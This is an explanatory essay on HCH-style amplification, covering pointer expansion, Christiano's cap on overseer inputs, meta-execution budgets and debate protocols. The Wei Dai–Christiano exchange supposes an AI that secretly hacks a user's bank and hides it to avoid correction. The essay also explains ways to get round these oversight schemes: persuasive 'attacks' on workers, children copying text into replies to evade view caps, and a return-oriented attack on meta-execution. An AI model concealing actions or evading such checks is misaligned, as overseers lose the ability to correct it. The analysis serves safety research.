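# Limits on pointer expansion: can one node in an HCH-style system see the whole computation?

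## Nodes, pointers and the limit on what one node may see

HCH, short for "Humans consulting HCH", is a thought experiment in AI alignment about how far one person's judgment could go with help from copies of that person. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, first published it in 2016. A later posting, *Humans Consulting HCH* (paulfchristiano, 2018), describes a man named Hugh who owns a question-answering machine. The machine answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the same machine. So Hugh consults a copy of himself, who may consult further copies, and the result is a tree of people who each work on one question. Each person is a node, and the root is the node that receives the original question and returns the final answer.

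The tree is useful only if questions get smaller on the way down, because if every copy passes its question on unchanged, no question is ever answered. A workable rule is for each node to answer what it can, split anything harder into subquestions, and build its own answer from the replies.

Nobody can build an infinite tree, so a commenter under the post asked about a finite one with ten levels, in which each person thinks for one day and makes ten queries. If the root counts as the first level, that takes about 1.1 billion person-days. paulfchristiano guessed that such a tree could roughly "go from no calculus to general relativity", at least with pointers added to the model. The commenter was not sure, since a day is too short even to become fluent in calculus.

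Iterated amplification trains a model to approximate such a tree. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, start with a human expert H and an untrained model X. H takes a question, asks X a series of subquestions, and writes an answer from the replies. X then learns to predict the answers that H and X produce together. That makes X a slightly better assistant, so the next round of answers is slightly better too. If all goes well, X eventually approximates an exponentially large team of copies of H.

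Some questions come with a text that H could never read in full, such as a long design document. For these, Christiano and colleagues let H look at small parts of the text as needed and split the question until each piece depends on a few isolated facts. They tested the method on five toy tasks, including finding the distance between two points in a graph. A hard-coded procedure stood in for the human, so the tests don't show whether people can split up real problems this way. The limit on what could be seen applied only to the overseer. The model that imitated H never saw the whole context, but X, the model in training, encoded every fact in it.

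### Pointers

If nodes exchange only plain text, a node can pass on only what it has read and can fit into a message. Ought, a non-profit that studied this kind of decomposition with human workers, gave the example of asking why the protagonist of a novel crashed the car, where the novel is too long to include in the question. The same limit applies to long answers that a node returns to its parent.

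The fix is to let messages contain pointers, short labels that stand for a piece of data. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* introduces them with arithmetic. A worker has 15 minutes and must find 351 × 5019. She asks other workers for 300 × 5019 and 50 × 5019, then has someone add up the results. If she puts square brackets around the numbers when she asks, the next worker sees only this:

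> What is #1 * #2?

That worker can pass a pointer on unread, for instance by asking someone else "Is #1 equal to 1?" He can also expand a pointer, which programmers call dereferencing. For example, if he gives the command to view #2, he sees the number 5019.

If a worker chooses an action without opening pointer #1, the system can reuse that action for every value #1 might have. Leaving pointers closed also does little to limit what the group can compute. A Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, works on one cell of a tape at a time, so Ought pointed out that each worker could carry out a single step while seeing only the current cell. A group working this way can run any algorithm. If it fails at a problem, that is probably because workers with 15 minutes each could not come up with the right algorithm.

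### Why keep a node's view small

One reason for the limit is security. Christiano's *Universality and security amplification* defines an attack as a sequence of messages that makes a cooperative agent stop cooperating. His example is a clever argument that persuades a worker to sabotage the group. Adding copies does not help, because ten copies of one person will all fall for the same argument. A commenter on the HCH post imagined a worse attack, in which an answer brainwashes its reader into returning the same answer. Such an answer could pass from node to node until it reached the root.

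Let $k_A$ be the complexity of the simplest attack on one person, and $k_0$ the complexity of the most basic questions, which nobody can usefully split further. Christiano's hope depends on $k_0$ being less than $k_A$. If it is, the group can cut any dangerous input into pieces simpler than the simplest attack, so no worker ever sees an attack. He felt fairly safe about a worker who faces 10⁸ possible queries, but unsafe about one who faces 10³⁰.

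Splitting an input across pointers protects a worker only if something stops a single node from opening all of them. If a persuasive 500-word argument is split across five pointers, with 100 words behind each, a worker who opens all five has still read the whole argument.

The other reason is that small steps are easier to check. In Ought's design each worker sees only a question, the answers to its subquestions and whatever pointers they contain, and works for a short time. The system records what each worker saw when they acted, and workers don't build up a private understanding that goes unrecorded. A bad result would have to come from a sequence of steps that people endorsed one by one. Ought called this a better starting point but "far from a guarantee".

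Every step can look sensible on its own while the whole goes wrong, and if no one sees the whole, no one notices. Ought raised this problem itself and proposed a "reflect" command that gives a worker a pointer to the entire tree of work. Auditing the whole therefore calls for at least one worker with access to a great deal of the tree, even though a single step is easier to audit when its worker sees little.

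Newer evidence, unrelated to attackers, also supports small views for nodes that are language models. In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained two models on the same records of step-by-step work. One read the full record before each step, and the other read only the text of the current subtask. On problems like those in training, the full-record model needed more data to match the restricted model. On records only modestly longer than the training ones, its accuracy collapsed, while the restricted model stayed accurate. This is partly because an inner subtask returns a value that stays in the full-record model's view and, in the training data, happens to equal the final answer. The model can therefore learn to copy that value, which a node that never sees it cannot do.

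### Three quantities a limit can cap

People who say that a node "sees only a little" may mean any of three quantities, and a design can cap one without capping the others.

**Visible at once** is the content in front of a node at one moment. Yang, Srebro and Li (2026), in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, make this precise for a model that can pause, give a subtask to a fresh copy of itself, and resume with only the copy's answer added to its text. The paused contexts pile up in a stack $S$. The authors measure the stack in two ways:

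$$\text{local space} = \max_{s \in S} |s|, \qquad \text{global space} = \sum_{s \in S} |s|$$

Local space is the length of the longest single context, and global space is the total length of all contexts. Only local space has to fit into the model's window. In principle, a small local space barely reduces what the model can compute. With contexts of length proportional to $S(n)$, where $S(n)$ is at least the input length $n$, recursion can provably solve any problem that takes up to $2^{O(S(n))}$ steps. An ordinary model that writes everything into one sequence would need an exponentially longer context.

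The theorem shows that no node needs to see the whole computation, but it has two limitations. The recursion may have to go exponentially deep, and every context in the proof contains the entire input, plus a few tokens to mark the place in the computation. The theorem therefore does not show that a node can work without seeing the whole input.

**Lifetime intake** is everything a node has received from its first input to its final reply. If text only accumulates, this equals what is visible at the end, but if text can be removed, lifetime intake can be larger. Ought considered workspaces in which a new result overwrites an old one, and many language-model systems summarise old text and then delete it. A node in such a system can read a million words while seeing only three hundred at a time. Lifetime intake is usually the relevant measure for the security argument, because a person who has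 read a corrupting argument is still affected after it scrolls off the screen. A model may retain nothing of the deleted text itself, but the notes it wrote under the influence of that text remain.

**What arrives through children's answers** is the third quantity. These answers count towards lifetime intake, but a cap on opening pointers does not limit them. A root can leave #1 closed, ask a child to summarise it, and learn a good deal about data it never viewed. In HCH this is the whole purpose of having children. An expansion budget, a cap on how many pointers a node may open or how much it may see by opening them, is therefore only as tight as the limit on answer length. If a child may reply at any length, it can open the pointer itself and copy the content into its reply.

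### What a node could read if it tried

The reachable set of a node is all the data it would see if it followed every pointer it holds, then every pointer it found inside those, and so on until it found nothing new. This set can include data the node has not read.

One pointer can give a worker access to a large amount of data. Ought stores a book as a chain in which each passage ends with a pointer to the next. A worker who asks to view #1 gets the opening line and #2, and viewing #2 gives the next line and #3, so a worker who starts with #1 can read the whole book. A worker who receives only #3 can read from there to the end but cannot get back to the opening, because no pointer leads backwards. For the Turing-machine tape, Ought suggested linking the cells in both directions so that workers can move either way. A worker with a pointer to any one cell can then reach the entire tape.

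Likewise, a node can reach the whole computation only if the pointers it was given lead to all of it. Under the basic rules, most nodes can reach much less than that. A child gets a question and the pointers inside it, which need not lead to its parent's notes or its siblings' work. A node may be able to reach more once it receives answers, since these can contain pointers it did not have before.

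A designer can therefore limit what a node sees in two ways. Withholding pointers shrinks the reachable set, however long the node keeps expanding pointers. A budget limits how much of the reachable set one node can view, without changing the set itself. In Christiano's meta-execution, for instance, each view counts as one operation toward the budget.

### An example with 1,111 messages

A tree with three levels below the root, in which every node above the bottom level has ten children, contains 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,111 nodes. If each node writes one 100-word message, the messages total 111,100 words. Suppose each message also holds pointers to the messages of the node's children. A node that receives a pointer to the root's message can then reach all 1,111 messages, while one that receives a pointer to the top message of one of the ten branches can reach 111, about a tenth of the total.

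Suppose the person at the top has a 15-minute limit and no other restriction. At 250 words a minute, with no time spent thinking or typing, she can read 3,750 words, which is 37 messages, or about 3% of the tree. If she works down from the top, she reads the root, its ten children and 26 of the hundred messages below them, but none of the thousand at the bottom. The time limit therefore caps how many pointers she can open, even without an explicit budget. A longer limit would raise that cap. Reading the whole tree takes about seven and a half hours, so a person with a full working day could finish it.

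A language model has no such time limit. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) gives the context window of GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, as 272,000 tokens. At the usual rough rate of four tokens to three words, the 111,100 words come to about 148,000 tokens, so the model can hold all 1,111 messages at once. Its window has room for about 2,000 such messages, compared with the person's limit of 37. A fourth level would push the tree past a million words, which is too much for the window. But the window limits only what is visible at once, and a model that summarises as it goes could still work through the rest. Putting models in the nodes of a design made for people therefore removes a limit that the design never stated.

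How much a node sees also depends on how long its children's answers can be. Suppose the root opens no pointers and asks each of its ten children for a report on its branch. If each report is limited to 100 words, the root reads 1,000 words about 1,110 messages. If there is no limit, the children can copy out their branches in full, and the root reads all 111,000 words.

A model can hold all that text and still use it poorly. Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5 a task of 131,000 tokens, close to the size of this example, in which the answer depends on nearly every line, and it scored 44 out of 100. On a version that requires comparing pairs of entries, it scored 0.1 with only 32,000 tokens to read. So a model with the whole tree in its window may still miss a contradiction between two distant messages, which is a reason not to rely on it as the one node that checks everything. Such models do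 reliably find a single phrase in a very long text, which is a much easier task. A corrupting passage is probably closer to that case, since it does its damage if the model notices that passage alone.

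## Christiano's proposal to restrict each overseer to a small set of inputs

Christiano hopes that simple questions are safe. A design based on that hope needs a way to measure complexity and a way to check that simple questions are harmless. His post on security amplification (building a group that is harder to attack than any of its members) sketches both. The result is a limit on how many different inputs one worker should ever face, and how well that limit holds depends on how many pointers the worker may open.

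### Complexity as improbability

Christiano measures the complexity of a query by how unlikely a person would be to come up with it. Imagine someone who generates queries at random, using any strategy that isn't actively malicious, such as typing random characters or asking about events in their own life. Half the time they use one particular strategy: they pick a random query and take a subquestion that comes up in answering it. If $\mu(Q)$ is the probability that this process produces the query $Q$, then the complexity of $Q$ is

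$$k(Q) = -\log \mu(Q)$$

With logarithms to base 2, a query that turns up once in 100 million draws has a complexity of about 27 bits.

The subquestion strategy tends to make pieces simpler than wholes. "When did [a] happen?" could come up while someone works out whether [a] caused the Great Depression, or whether it was a consequence of the Spanish flu. Each of these parent queries adds to the subquestion's probability. If every parent $Q_i$ has $N$ subquestions, then for a subquestion $Q'$

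$$\mu(Q') \geq \frac{1}{2N} \sum_i \mu(Q_i)$$

So $Q'$ is simpler than any parent that accounts for less than $1/(2N)$ of the parents' total probability. With 16 subquestions per parent, that fraction is 1/32, and each subquestion must discard about five bits of information about where it came from. Christiano was sure this definition was not the right one and expected a better one to replace it.

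Opening a pointer can restore those bits. A node that reads only "When did [a] happen?" has little chance of guessing the parent query. If it opens [a] and finds the Wall Street crash of 1929, it can reasonably guess that the parent query was about the Great Depression, and its input may now be nearly as complex as its parent's.

Christiano suggested a brute-force search for attacks to check that simple questions are safe. Someone who writes a query every 30 seconds, 40 hours a week, produces about 200,000 a year, so ten people produce about two million. He guessed that people looking for attacks would find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling would. On those assumptions, a year's work by ten people is equivalent to between 20 million and 2 billion random queries, so testing 100 million (10⁸) is feasible. He would have been surprised if such a search turned up an attack on a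 careful overseer, so he felt fairly safe at 10⁸. He gave no similar calculation for 10³⁰, and he wasn't sure where between the two figures attacks would start to appear.

### Low- and high-bandwidth overseers

William Saunders, an alignment researcher, pointed out in 2018 that Christiano's writings suggest two different ways to understand the person in a node. A high-bandwidth overseer has between 15 minutes and a day, and reads as much of the input as time allows. A low-bandwidth overseer is allowed to process only inputs from a small finite set, which has to cover both the original query and the answers to subqueries.

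Saunders took Christiano's two figures as sizes for this input set and converted them into amounts of text or image. A set of 10⁸ inputs, which is fairly safe, corresponds to about ten words of typical English, five arbitrary lowercase letters, or six pixels with 16 shades of grey. A set of 10³⁰, which is unsafe, corresponds to 38 words, 20 letters, or 24 pixels.

Christiano's own figures counted random draws rather than the members of a set. The two counts can differ, since even a set with one member is dangerous if that member is an attack. But they roughly agree if the set consists of the most common queries, because probabilities add up to one and so at most 10⁸ queries can each have a probability of 10⁻⁸ or more. Christiano described such a set when he proposed an "impoverished overseer" who can respond only to the billion most common queries.

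Once the input set is finite, a lookup table can replace the overseer. Someone could show her every input in advance and write down what she does with each. Saunders inferred that anyone who doubts that many copies of a lookup table could do a task should also doubt that many copies of a low-bandwidth overseer could do it. At 200,000 entries a year, a table with 10⁸ entries would take 500 person-years to fill in, which is a lot of work but possible, while nobody could fill in a table with 10³⁰ entries.

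The table also makes the security argument clearer. The table's entries are fixed, so an attack would have to exploit one that the person got wrong, and reviewers can look for such entries before anyone relies on the table. A high-bandwidth system can't be checked this way, and it gets riskier as it grows because every extra copy is another chance for an attack to get in and spread.

A commenter under Saunders's post suggested combining the two kinds of overseer by using a high-bandwidth tree only to work out the rules that a low-bandwidth overseer should follow. Perhaps a tree of 10¹⁵ nodes could do this safely even if one of 10²⁰ would probably run into an attack. But a corrupted tree could hide the attack in the rules it returned, and the attack could then corrupt the people who checked them.

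### Each opened pointer multiplies the count

An attack can be a sequence of messages, so the limit has to cover everything a node has read. But Christiano's post doesn't give a rule for how the count grows as a node opens more messages.

Such a rule is easy to derive. Suppose a node starts from a fixed question, and each message it opens is one of $M$ possibilities. Suppose also that the node is deterministic, meaning that it always does the same thing after reading the same text. Before it opens anything, it has one possible history. It opens a pointer, sees one of $M$ messages, and now has $M$ possible histories. It may choose its next pointer in the light of what it just read, but each history leads to only one choice, so choosing adds nothing to the count. The next message multiplies the count by $M$ again. After $k$ expansions,

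$$\text{number of possible histories} \leq M^k$$

This holds even if the node has thousands of pointers to choose from. It is an upper limit, and the true number is lower if some combinations of messages never occur. To keep the number of histories within a cap $B$, it is enough that $k \leq \log B / \log M$, which gives these budgets:

| What one expansion shows | $M$ | Expansions within 10⁸ | Expansions within 10³⁰ |
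|---|---|---|---|
| One bit | 2 | 26 | 99 |
| One pixel with 16 shades | 16 | 6 | 24 |
| One of 1,000 messages | 1,000 | 2 | 10 |
| One word from a list of 10,000 | 10,000 | 2 | 7 |

With 1,000 possible messages, two expansions allow a million histories. At Christiano's rate of 200,000 a year, one person could review all of them in five years. Three expansions allow a billion histories, which is over the 10⁸ mark and would take 5,000 person-years to review. Ten expansions allow 10³⁰ histories.

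The budget of two messages is too high if the question can vary. If the question is also one of 1,000 possibilities, the node can open only one message, because a second would take the number of possible inputs past 10⁸. Answers from children count in the same way as opened pointers, since Saunders's input set covers the results of subqueries, so the node could read its question and a single reply. If the question and each reply had only ten possibilities, it could read the question and seven replies. The count also assumes that the node starts each task with no memory of earlier ones. If one person works through a hundred tasks and remembers them, her input includes the history of all hundred.

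Without a cap on expansions, the bound disappears, however small the messages are, as long as each has at least two possible values. Finite data keeps the number of possible histories finite, but it can still be very large. If each of the 1,111 messages in the earlier example were one of 1,000 possibilities, a root that opened them all could have up to 10³³³³ different histories.

### What people lose when they see only pieces

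A cap this tight also prevents people from using some of their skills. Wei Dai, a frequent critic of Christiano's proposals, gave translation as an example. A bilingual person can translate a sentence well without being able to explain how, but she has to see the whole sentence, so she can't use this skill if the system splits the sentence up. Christiano accepted this and still proposed to go on splitting tasks. After enough rounds, he wrote, the system might have no knowledge of French and only be able to recommend a dictionary. It would then have to relearn what it needs from outside sources, including human experts.

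Wei Dai thought the system would lose more than its knowledge of French. People also rely on knowledge they can't put into words when they interpret requests or try to be corrigible, which roughly means being helpful and keeping the user in control. A person with a shallow grasp of a language often fails to notice that a sentence is ambiguous, so an overseer who sees only fragments would take requests too literally without realising it. Wei Dai also didn't think outside experts would solve the problem. An attack may corrupt them if the system shows them large chunks of input, but the system loses the same knowledge if it shows them only small ones.

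Christiano answered by separating motives from skill. Wei Dai had imagined asking an AI to make money and having it secretly hack his bank because it didn't know this was against his morals. Christiano considered this a failure of competence. It would be a failure of corrigibility if the AI hid the hack because it knew the user would otherwise correct it. He hoped to find a small core of reasoning that never works against the user in this way and that gets better at understanding the user as amplification adds more copies, though he didn't expect it to be good at this from the start. He considered the objection reasonable but not decisive, and Wei Dai acknowledged that he had misunderstood what Christiano meant by corrigibility.

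If such a core exists, this reply addresses the worry that small pieces would make the system hostile. It does less to address the worry that the system would perform poorly. To translate a sentence, Christiano suggested splitting it in two, listing the plausible meanings of each half, and asking which pairs of meanings make sense together. Wei Dai pointed out that this takes explicit knowledge of linguistics, which may be harder for a model to learn than translation. In that case the system would fall behind an ordinary model trained on pairs of translated sentences. Christiano agreed that iterated amplification has this limitation in general.

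In a 2019 exchange with Wei Dai, alignment researcher Evan Hubinger also thought a low-bandwidth overseer was unlikely to be competitive, though he would have liked it to work. He preferred to handle strange inputs with a version of HCH that filters them. Dai recalled that Christiano had last put the odds at about 50/50 between low- and high-bandwidth overseers.

### What a judge can settle from six pixels

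Debate, a related proposal in which two AI systems argue and a weaker judge picks the winner, provides some evidence on how much an overseer can decide from very little input. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) reports a test using images of handwritten digits. Both debaters see the image, and one claims the correct digit while the other claims a wrong one. They take turns revealing one pixel to the judge, who sees only four or six pixels in total. The debaters can't lie about a pixel's value, but they can choose which non-blank pixels to reveal.

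The judge was a neural network trained on random selections of non-blank pixels. The table gives its accuracy on such selections, followed by the honest debater's win rate, averaged over who moved first.

| Pixels shown | Random pixels | Debate, liar may change the false digit | Debate, liar commits to one false digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

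Part of the jump in the last column comes from giving the judge an easier task. With random pixels, the judge picks one of ten digits, but once the liar has committed to a digit, the judge only chooses between two. (To get credit for an image, the honest debater must still beat all nine false digits in separate games.) The middle column is a cleaner comparison because the judge still picks among ten, and there the gain is only 15 points with six pixels and 11.5 with four. The debaters were search programs rather than trained models. They explored 10,000 continuations before each move with full access to the judge, so the results show what near-perfect play can do.

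Six pixels exceed Saunders's standard for a low-bandwidth input when the debaters choose which pixels to show. His conversion counts only the shades of pixels in fixed positions, but here each position also gives the judge information. There are about 1.6 × 10¹⁰ ways to pick even four positions on a 28-by-28 grid, and about a billion if only the central 20-by-20 area is in use. Both numbers are above 10⁸ before counting the shades. The choice of positions adds to the count because someone other than the judge makes it, whereas a node that picks its own pointers adds nothing to the count by choosing them.

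Irving and colleagues also built a website where people could play a version with photographs of cats and dogs. The judge doesn't see the photograph, but the debaters may talk freely, and each may reveal one pixel. If the honest player points to the cat's green eye and the liar calls it a blade of grass, the honest player can answer that grass would continue above or below that spot. The argument narrows until one pixel can settle it. In informal games between skilled players, lying was extremely difficult. But the game limited only how much of the image the judge saw, not how much talk the judge heard, and Christiano wanted to keep persuasive talk away from overseers.

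Christiano had played three rounds of a similar game and took them as strong evidence that amplification could classify images. A commenter under Saunders's post replied that this works only if people can explain the difference between the categories. Most people can tell two similar faces apart without being able to say what distinguishes them. This is the translation problem again, and classifying digits or cats and dogs doesn't test it.

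*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reviews several later experiments with language models, which gave mixed results. Debate did not significantly outperform asking the weak judge directly when the debaters had no information that the judge lacked. The findings were mostly negative when human judges with no coding experience watched models debate about code. Training models to debate about a text improved the judge's accuracy by about 4%. The digit experiment belongs with the favourable cases, since its judge saw almost none of the image. A node with unopened pointers also lacks information, so the results give some hope that others could help it choose what to read, but less hope for cases where the node has the facts and lacks the expertise to use them.

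### Checking a long computation with a few human judgements

A theoretical result is more optimistic, at least for work that someone can write out step by step. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, proved that a verifier can check such work with a constant number of human judgements, however many steps it has. One debater writes out the whole computation. The other names a step it claims is wrong, along with the earlier results used in that step. The verifier reads only those entries and checks the step, consulting a human if it requires judgement. If the computation has $T$ steps and each question to the human has length $l$, the verifier's total work grows only as $l \log T$.

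The paper's example is a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. One model goes through the literature and records its reasons whenever it leaves out a study. Suppose it estimates a 3/4 probability that a person would find a clear flaw in a certain study, and the other model disputes this. Only that question goes to human raters, and the first model wins if roughly three-quarters of them see the flaw.

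A constant number of judgements can still be large. When human answers vary, the number grows with $K^2$, where $K$ measures how strongly small shifts in individual judgements can change the final result. Even with $K = 1$, the constants in the published protocol give about 20 million judgements on the disputed step, using natural logarithms. A version checked in the proof language Lean uses different constants. For the limit on a single node, the total matters less than what each rater reads, and each rater can answer just one question.

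The theorem puts no cap on the length of that question. To judge whether a study has a flaw, a rater may need to read several pages, far more than the 38 words that correspond to 10³⁰ inputs. She can apply all her unspoken knowledge to those pages, so the method avoids part of Wei Dai's objection, but it gives up part of the security. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also leave open what happens if human judgement is wrong on some subset of questions. An attack on the rater is one such case, so the theorem assumes away the danger that Christiano's cap is meant to remove.

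Another open problem in the 2024 paper is that a dishonest debater may quickly produce an argument that an honest one would need exponential time to refute. The same three researchers worked on this problem in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), again aiming to ask humans as few questions as possible. According to *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), the newer protocol handles a broader class of problems, those that split recursively into parts, and still works for debaters with limited computing power.

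*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to Christiano's cap because it counts every bit the judge reads. It considers a question that a circuit of $s$ simple logic gates could answer. One debater, Alice, writes down the output of every gate. The other, Bob, points to a gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads Bob's pointer, which takes $\log_2 s$ bits, and then three more bits for the gate's output and its two inputs. For a circuit with a million gates, this is about 23 bits.

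By the $M^k$ rule with $M = 2$, a judge who reads 23 bits has at most about 8.4 million possible histories, which is under 10⁸. The cap would allow circuits of up to about 12 million gates. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use Saunders's substitution in one of their proofs, replacing the judge with a lookup table that lists what to read next after each series of answers. For questions of this kind, a reader small enough to be checked exhaustively can still settle disputes about a computation far larger than anything it reads.

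The same counting limits what such a judge can decide. A judge who reads $\ell$ bits, choosing each based on the ones before, can reach fewer than $2^\ell$ different places across all possible histories. If the right answer depends on every one of $n$ input bits, the judge must therefore read at least $\log_2 n$ bits. A cap of 10⁸ histories lets the judge read 26 bits, which is too few to settle a question that depends on each of 100 million input bits, no matter how good the debaters are. Letting the judge choose at random what to read reduces the number of bits needed by at most about three.

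These results assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power. They also assume that the judge already knows the circuit, including which gates feed which, and the 23 bits don't include that knowledge. For a question like whether a translation reads well, someone would first have to write the circuit, and nobody can spell out the knowledge it would need. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also leave open whether debates between real language models need as few queries as the theory predicts.

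## The operation budget in meta-execution

Most questions don't come with a circuit, so the workers have to figure out how to split them. Christiano's procedure for this is meta-execution, in which copies of one agent work on an input that none of them has to read in full. It has an explicit budget of operations, which limits the group's total work but puts almost no limit on what one agent reads.

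### Messages, agents and four actions

The basic unit is the message, a piece of text that can contain pointers. Each pointer leads either to another message or to an agent, which is Christiano's word for a node. Large objects are trees of messages. The process starts with a generic question such as "What should an agent in state [red] do after receiving input [blue]?", where the colours in brackets are pointers. The system creates an agent and shows it this one message. The agent can then do four things:

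- look at a part of the tree that it can't yet see, by naming a pointer;
- spawn a new agent and receive a pointer to it;
- send a message to an agent and see the reply;
- reply to whoever asked the question, which ends its own work.

Suppose an agent has to find the smallest element of [list]. It looks at [list] and sees "the list with first element [green] and remaining elements [purple]". It asks a new agent for the smallest element of [purple] and gets back a pointer, [black]. Then it asks another agent which of [green] and [black] is smaller, and returns that agent's answer. The first agent never opens a number, and the agent that makes the comparison opens only two.

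Christiano described meta-execution as HCH combined with functional programming and "a level of indirection". Donovan, a LessWrong user who found the last part confusing, guessed that the indirection was mainly for security, and that without it the first agent would start from the specific question someone wanted answered. On that reading, the generic question lets the first agent start work without reading the input and have other agents break the input into parts before anyone sees much of it.

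Christiano imagined an agent that fails whenever it sees the phrase "not playing solitaire". If a sentence containing the phrase arrives as a pointer to a list of characters, the agents can group the characters into words, then represent each word by a copy of the agent that has seen it and can answer questions about it. Other agents build up the meaning by questioning these copies, so the group might understand the sentence without anyone reading it. But the rules don't require the agents to work this way, and any agent with a pointer to the full text may open it.

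Messages never change. An agent that asks for a sorted version of [purple] gets a pointer to a new message, and [purple] still points to the original. Christiano's reason was that an agent can't safely alter data unless it knows how everyone else expects to use it, and an agent with a small view wouldn't know that. If messages can't change, the agent only has to work out a good answer to the question it was asked.

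Agents don't change either. When agent A answers a question, the system leaves A as it was and adds a copy, A′, that remembers the exchange. Each copy in the chain has therefore read more than the one before it. Anyone with a pointer to A′ can ask it about what it remembers.

The system turns the final reply into text one small answer at a time, by asking further questions such as what the first character is, what its numeric code is, and whether that number is zero, odd or even.

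### What the budget limits

The first agent starts with a fixed budget, for example 10⁹ operations. Each view uses one operation, and so does each message it sends. With every question, it must also give the recipient part of its remaining budget to use in finding the answer. The recipient may return whatever is left. An agent that runs out must reply at once, though its reply can be an error message that asks for more resources.

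Suppose an agent receives $b$ operations, makes $v$ views and sends $m$ messages. If it hands over $t_i$ operations with message $i$ and gets $r_i$ back, then

$$v + m + \sum_i (t_i - r_i) \leq b$$

No agent can return more budget than it received, so the whole group's views and messages can total at most the starting 10⁹. This limits total work, but $v$ can still be as large as $b$, because an agent that delegates nothing can use its whole share on views. The agent also remembers what it has seen.

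In the 1,111-message tree from earlier, an agent with a pointer to the top message can read the whole tree in 1,111 operations, about a millionth of the starting budget. If each agent divides its budget equally among ten children, the budget per agent falls tenfold with each level. Five levels below the first agent, it is still about 10,000 operations, enough to read the tree nine times. Six levels below, it is about 1,000, slightly too few to read the tree once. The limit is therefore loosest for the first agent, whose reply decides what the system does.

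A tight budget can even encourage one agent to read everything, because this can take fewer operations than dividing the work. Finding the smallest of 1,000 numbers by the method above takes about five operations per number, or 5,000 in total: one to look at the list, two to send the questions, and two for the comparing agent to open the numbers. An agent that goes through the list alone needs only about 2,000, because it opens each link of the list and each number once.

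### A separate allowance for views

The smallest fix would be a second allowance, only for views, that nobody can transfer or increase. If each agent started with eleven views, A′ would have to inherit whatever A had left, because the system copies agents after every action. Otherwise a follow-up question would give all eleven views back to an agent that still remembered what it had read.

This cap stops an agent from opening the whole tree itself, but the agent can still ask children to repeat what they read. The first child opens the top message and the ten below it, then returns all eleven texts and the 100 pointers it found. The agent passes each pointer to a new child, which opens that message and the ten under it. The 101 children read eleven messages each, or 1,111 in total. The agent has now read the whole tree without using any views of its own, and the group has used 1,212 operations,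 9% more than the 1,111 needed if the agent had opened every message itself.

Replies therefore have to count against the same allowance. Even then, the cap fails unless the length of replies is also limited. The same problem arose when the root asked for reports on its branches. If every child copies what it receives into its own reply, no agent reads more than eleven items, but each of the last ten items that the first agent reads contains 111 messages.

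| Limit on each agent | How one agent reads the most original text | Share of tree | Operations spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation budget only | Opens every pointer itself | 100% | 1,111 |
| Eleven views | Has 101 children copy out eleven messages each | 100% | 1,212 |
| Eleven views or replies | Opens one message and has ten children copy out their branches | 100% | 2,221 |
| Eleven views or replies, 100 words each | Opens eleven messages | 1% | 11 |

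Under the last rule an agent reads at most 1,100 words besides its question, whatever its children do. It can still learn about the rest of the tree from summaries, but each summary counts toward the limit. An agent that has reached the limit can't read another reply, so it must answer with what it has or pass a short note to a new agent that has read nothing. The repaired rule keeps one agent from seeing the whole tree, but 1,100 words is still far above the 38 words that Saunders matched to 10³⁰ possible inputs, so nobody could check in advance how an agent responds to everything it might read.

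### Compressed messages

The effect of a cap on the number of views also depends on how much fits into one view, which Christiano expected training to change. He thought efficient AI systems would end up using representations that people can't understand, and he proposed a way to train them while keeping a link to something people can read.

The method starts with a set $S$ of simple snippets, such as pieces of English that someone can read and understand in five seconds. A message's size is one, for its own snippet, plus the sizes of all the messages it points to. $M(S)$ is the set of messages of size at most 1,000. A human working with many copies of a trained agent can handle messages in $M(S)$, and this team trains an encoder and a decoder together. The encoder compresses a message and everything it points to, directly or indirectly, into a single symbol of a new language, $S^+$. The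 decoder turns the symbol back into a message, and the team judges how good the reconstruction is. Some details are lost, but the aim is to keep the most important ones.

A new agent learns to work directly on $S^+$, and the process repeats. One symbol of $S^+$ can stand for 1,000 snippets. A symbol of the next language, $S^{++}$, can stand for 1,000 symbols of $S^+$, or a million snippets.

At 250 words a minute, a five-second snippet is about 20 words, so a 100-word message counts as five snippets. Each of the ten branches in the example tree then has a size of 555, which fits into one symbol of $S^+$. An agent that reads this language can read the top message and all ten branches in eleven views. After another round of training, the whole tree fits into one symbol, so the agent needs only one view. With the same budget that let a reader of English see 1% of the tree, the agent can now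 see all of it except whatever the encoder dropped.

Counting the unpacked size against the budget would restore the cap, but then an agent could hardly use the compressed language, which Christiano wanted because systems without it would probably fall behind. Limiting bits is a better fix. If every symbol is at most $c$ bits long, it has at most $2^c$ possible values, and the counting rule for overseers with few possible inputs applies as before. Compression can't get around a limit on bits, but it can use those bits well, so an agent may still learn the main points of the whole computation from a very short code.

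Compression also makes the work harder for people to check, because they have to unpack a symbol before they can read it. Each round of training can make the unpacked version 1,000 times longer, so after three rounds one symbol could stand for a billion snippets.

### A safe agent in a system that isn't

Even a perfect cap on each agent would leave the group open to attack. In his 2018 post *Prize for probable problems*, Christiano offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach was doomed. The commenter eric_langlois won $3,000 of it for an argument about meta-execution.

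The argument starts from Ought's claim that meta-execution can run any program with suitable agents, which Ought had presented as a strength of its design. This doesn't mean that every group of agents will run any program it finds in its input, but eric_langlois pointed out that computer systems tend to acquire the ability to run arbitrary programs by accident. In a return-oriented programming attack, the attacker can't add code to a program and only influences which pieces of the existing code run next, but that is often enough to build an arbitrary program out of those pieces.

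Agents in meta-execution could serve as those pieces. Each would see a small, harmless question and answer it honestly, while the sequence of questions carried out a program hidden in the input. No agent would have to be corrupted, so limiting what each one reads would not prevent the attack. The operation budget would only limit the length of the attacker's program, and eric_langlois didn't think that helped. If every step of the program took ten operations, a budget of 10⁹ would still allow 100 million steps.

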